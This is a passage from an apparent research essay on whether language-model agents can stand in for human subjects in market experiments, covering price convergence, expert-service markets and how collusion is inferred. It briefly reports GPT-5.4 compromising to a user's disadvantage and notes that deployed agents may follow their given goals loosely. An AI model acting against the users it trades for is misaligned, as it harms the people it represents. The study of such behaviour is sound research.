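Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices settled steadily, as the human subjects' did. It was the smallest of the three models, and its prices were still more spread out at the end than the subjects' had been at almost any point. The human figures come from a single session in which people could call out offers freely, so part of the difference may come from the turn-taking. Even so, a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person.

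*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports another mismatch, in markets where consumers buy services from experts. In the human experiment, about 50 to 60 percent of sellers took part. Among language-model agents, participation was often close to 100 percent, but the business went to fewer sellers. Some consumer agents also did not follow their payoffs, since they kept going to the experts even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying out.

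A claim that one rule serves people better than another therefore needs human results for at least some of the rules, with the same payoffs. The models should reproduce the difference between those rules, not just people's average behavior under one of them. If they do, their results for a rule that hasn't been tested with people are a reasonable prediction to check in a human experiment. The human results may still not hold outside the laboratory, which is a separate question that Smith called parallelism.

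If the conclusion is about AI agents, the models do not have to resemble people, because they are the population of interest or at least a sample of it. GPT-5.4's habit of waiting too long to trade and a tendency to compromise to a user's disadvantage are then findings about markets where such agents might operate. The researcher still needs assigned payoffs to show what the rules do when the agents' goals are fixed. But deployed agents get their goals from developers and users, and they may follow those goals less closely than agents in a carefully tested experiment. A second set of runs with realistic deployment prompts would show how the institution performs in that case.

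Conclusions about AI agents can also be wrong when they rely on a benchmark based on human behavior. Economists often suspect collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level, because competing human traders tend to reach that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices averaged $2.33 in the first round and were still at $2.13 in the fifth. Struski and colleagues point out that high prices are weak evidence of collusion if a model would set high prices anyway, so an investigator would first have to find out what prices the same agents set when they are not colluding.
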